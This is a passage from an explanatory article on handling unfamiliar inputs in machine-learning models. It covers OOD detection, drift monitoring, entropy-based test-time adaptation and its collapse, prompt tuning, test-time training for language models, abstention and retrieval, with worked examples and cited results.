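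With a larger CLIP model, AUROC on ImageNet was 91.5% and the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell to 38.2%. A service that received a million images a day, 1% of them unfamiliar, would still get many false alarms. The detector would catch about 6,200 of the 10,000 unfamiliar images but also flag 49,500 familiar ones, so only 11% of its alarms would be right. If people reviewed every alarm, their time would probably cost more than the computation. CLIP calculates the similarities anyway, while the ratio method for text has to run two language models.

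### Unfamiliar compared with what

Ming and colleagues define "unfamiliar" by the task's class names. For a bird classifier, a tree is OOD no matter how many trees CLIP saw in pretraining, and a bird drawn in a completely new style is in-distribution. The likelihood ratio compares a text with the fine-tuning data. Neither method measures distance from the pretraining data, which outsiders often can't examine.

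A monitor can instead compare new inputs with recent ones. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LargeMonitor*, do this for models that keep learning from a stream of images. A separate vision model with fixed weights converts each batch to embeddings, and the system calculates the batch's similarity C_t to a store of recent images. It then adds up unusual drops:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (μ − C_t) − κσ)

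Here μ is the usual similarity, σ measures its normal variation, and κ sets how large a drop the system ignores. If μ = 0.80, σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.5, a batch with a similarity of 0.70 adds 0.09 to the total. With an alarm level of 0.20, one such batch does not trigger an alarm, but three in a row do.

When incoming images differ enough from the baseline to trigger an alarm, a multimodal model processes the most unusual ones and identifies the cause. New classes may require new trainable parameters, while corrupted images are better skipped. Because the baseline comes from recent data, a slow enough drift could shift the baseline too and never trigger an alarm.

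### Entropy minimization

Test-time adaptation changes the model to suit the inputs it receives, without labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the model's own uncertainty as the training signal. They measure it by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Confident predictions are more often right, so Tent adjusts the model to make it more confident:

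1. For each batch of test images, recalculate the mean μ and spread σ of every feature in the network's normalization layers.
2. Rescale each feature as x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β, and predict the classes.
3. Change γ and β slightly to lower the average entropy of the predictions, and use the new values for the next batch.

These adjustable values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Recalculating the means and spreads alone cut the error rate on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the recalculation. Entropy minimization contributed more on ImageNet-C, where it lowered the error from 49.9% to 44.0%.

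Tent also helped a model trained on photographed house numbers read handwritten digits. But on the harder shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Lowering entropy makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. With two classes, let z be the log-odds of the first, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then

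dH/dz = −z · p · (1 − p)

A step that lowers entropy therefore raises z if z is positive and lowers z if z is negative, regardless of the correct answer.

Since all images share the same γ and β, they also affect each other's predictions. Suppose the model leans towards "normal" for 17 of 20 tissue images and equally strongly towards "tumor" for the other three. If changing a shared parameter moves all 20 predictions in the same direction, the 17 outweigh the three, and the model starts the next batch leaning even more towards "normal".

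Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, observed this with a tumor detector trained on one hospital's images. About half the images at each new hospital showed tumors. Entropy minimization raised the share of images the model labeled as showing tumors from 37.2% to 47.6% at one hospital, but lowered it from 15.0% to 0% at another. On photos with heavy fog, an ImageNet model labeled 25.5% of the images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% after, when the true share was 0.2%.

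*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that accuracy can also drop when adaptation runs too long. The first steps move the embeddings of test images closer to the training classes, but many further steps move them far away.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) proposes skipping images with high entropy and resetting the model when its average entropy becomes unusually low. Nielen and colleagues instead divide each image's loss by the share of images with the same predicted class, so that the two classes have equal influence even if 85% of predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumor". This prevented collapse in their tests.

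### Tuning a prompt for one image

Errors can't build up in this way if the system starts afresh for every image. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, keep CLIP's weights fixed and adjust only the prompt:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image, for 64 views in total.
2. Classify each view with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by each class name.
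3. Keep the most confident 10% of views and average their predicted probabilities.
4. Take one training step on the embeddings of the prompt's four words, to lower the entropy of that average.
5. Classify the image with the new prompt.

The average prediction has low entropy only if the predictions for the views are confident and agree. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 1 for one view and "wolf" a probability of 1 for another, each prediction has an entropy of 0 but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

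Test-time prompt tuning raised CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy on four ImageNet variants from 57.2% to 60.8%. Averaging 80 handwritten prompts gave 59.4% without any training at test time. Most of prompt tuning's remaining advantage came from ImageNet-A, and the handwritten prompts were slightly better on sketches and renditions. Tuning CLIP's image network in the same way worked worst of the options Shu and colleagues tried, perhaps because it distorts the pretrained features.

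In *Efficient Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a separate adjustment for every image takes too much computation for large-scale use. The training step may not be necessary, as *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) introduces MTA, which combines the embeddings of an image's views without training and runs much faster.

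In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) retested 15 methods under equal conditions. The table shows average percent accuracy on the four variants. ZERO simply takes a vote among the most confident views.

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | SigLIP |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 40.7 | 67.3 |
| Prompt tuning | 43.8 | 68.2 |
| MTA | 43.9 | 71.8 |
| ZERO | 44.2 | 72.4 |

The methods without training did at least as well as prompt tuning. The gains did not extend to specialized datasets such as flowers and aircraft, where ZERO lowered SigLIP's average accuracy from 73.9% to 71.4%. Sheng and colleagues also found that higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy behavior, such as confidence that matched accuracy less closely.

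### Learning from examples in the prompt

A user can also adapt a language model by putting solved examples in its prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, large models learned the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples alone, even when the examples came from a different dataset than the questions. Small models could do much worse with such examples.

Examples from a different distribution don't always worsen a model's performance. In the BOSS tests, a large model classified tweets slightly better when given Amazon reviews as examples than when given other tweets.

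Shu and colleagues found clearer effects when CLIP learned a prompt from examples. In one test, each problem included some pictures that showed an action, such as riding a bicycle, and others that did not, and the model had to decide whether a new picture showed it. Tuning the prompt on those pictures gave 66.6% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the best earlier method, a model trained to detect people's interactions with objects. But a prompt learned from labeled pictures of textures lowered accuracy on flowers from 61.8% to 33.4%.

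### Test-time training for language models

As a language model reads a prompt, each token is the correct answer to the model's previous prediction, so the model doesn't need to guess its own labels. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses these tokens as a training signal. Updating the whole model for every prompt would take too much computation, so the method updates only a small matrix W, known as fast weights, in some layers.

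For each token, the model calculates a key k, which works like an address, and a value v to store there. One training step on the loss −(Wk)·v changes the matrix to

W ← W + η · v kᵀ

where η is the step size. Suppose W starts at zero, η = 1, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). After the update, Wk = (0, 2), so the key retrieves the stored value. A similar key, (0.9, 0.1), retrieves (0, 1.8). The matrix stays the same size however long the prompt is.

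According to *Select-TTT* (2026), test-time training is hard to use in current models because many versions need special layers and expensive pretraining, and because updating after every token is slow on chips designed to process many tokens at once. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the special layers by updating the last matrix in each feed-forward block, which most language models already have. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on changing weights during use. Some of these methods keep what they learn for later conversations, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

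### Retrieval, tools and abstention

Adapting a model to its input can't supply a fact that is missing from both. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, so an operator can update the system by updating the collection. For exact calculations, the model can call a calculator or run a program.

If no source or tool helps, the system can abstain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if p − c(1 − p) > 0, or

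p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. This threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Entropy minimization can interfere with abstention because it raises confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### The parameter coverage ceiling

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the stage-by-stage definition of OOD, argue that some inputs need outside help because no practical change to the model's weights would be enough. For a set Θ of possible weights, they define the inputs within reach as

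R_ε(Θ) = { x : some θ′ in Θ has an expected loss of at most ε on x }

The parameter coverage ceiling is this set when Θ contains every configuration that practical adjustments can reach. They argue that two kinds of input always fall outside it. The first requires information that is in neither the model nor the data available at the time of use, such as recent news or private documents. The second requires more precise computation than any feasible weights can provide.

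Whether the claim holds depends on the meaning of "feasible", which Wang and colleagues deliberately define loosely. Their formula allows different weights for each input. For the question "Who won yesterday's election?", some weights would certainly produce the winner's name, but they are hard to find without the news, and retrieval would fail without it too. If a nightly training run on news articles counts as feasible, the model could learn many recent facts that way. If only a few training steps on the user's question count, the claim is true almost by definition.

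The argument about computation has a similar weakness, because developers now use reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, to teach models to break problems into steps. Wang and colleagues class working in steps as a response that leaves the weights unchanged. Tools still have a practical advantage in long calculations. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes 400 one-digit products, and a model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time would get them all right only 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67% of the time.

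Their second result is that outside resources extend the reachable set:

R_agentic = R_ε(Θ) ∪ R_external

Wang and colleagues themselves call this tautological, since adding a set to another can't make it smaller. It guarantees that some useful sequence of actions exists, but a real system may choose a different one. For example, a search can return an outdated page and cause the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. They concede that retrieval and tools introduce new errors, but argue that a person can inspect a retrieved document more easily than a model's unsupported claim.

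### Scaling, further training and retrieval

Wang and colleagues argue that larger models won't close the gap, because scaling can't supply facts from after training. Experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues support this, since their larger model went out of date about as fast as the smaller one. Further training can add later facts, but new ones keep appearing.

Giving a model relevant documents can make up for old training data. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave their models the relevant news article with each question, an older model did as well as one trained on an extra year of news. Because the researchers supplied the right article, the experiment did not include search errors.

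Weight updates can also work well. Shenfeld and colleagues used them to teach a model about recent natural disasters, and self-distillation was clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning. How a model is updated can therefore matter as much as the choice between updating and retrieval.

Retrieval can help even when it adds nothing new. Wallingford, Ramanujan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Priming for Sample-Efficient Adaptation*, searched a CLIP model's own pretraining data for captions that contained the class names. They averaged the embeddings of the matching images for each class and combined these averages with the usual caption embeddings. They compared this with fine-tuning on retrieved images (accuracies in percent):

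| Method | ImageNet | Aircraft | Flowers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 25.9 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuning on retrieved images | 70.3 | 26.2 | 72.2 |
| Neural Priming | 70.8 | 33.0 | 79.8 |

The model had already trained on these images, so it was failing to use information in its training data. Preparing the model for ImageNet with images from a collection of over 2 billion took less than two minutes on one graphics processor. The method needs access to the pretraining data, which rules out most proprietary models.

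Outside help also takes time, so Wang and colleagues suggest using it only when the system detects an unfamiliar input. This would miss many outdated facts. "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" is a familiar question even when the answer has just changed, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag it. Searching every time is safer for questions about office-holders, prices or laws.
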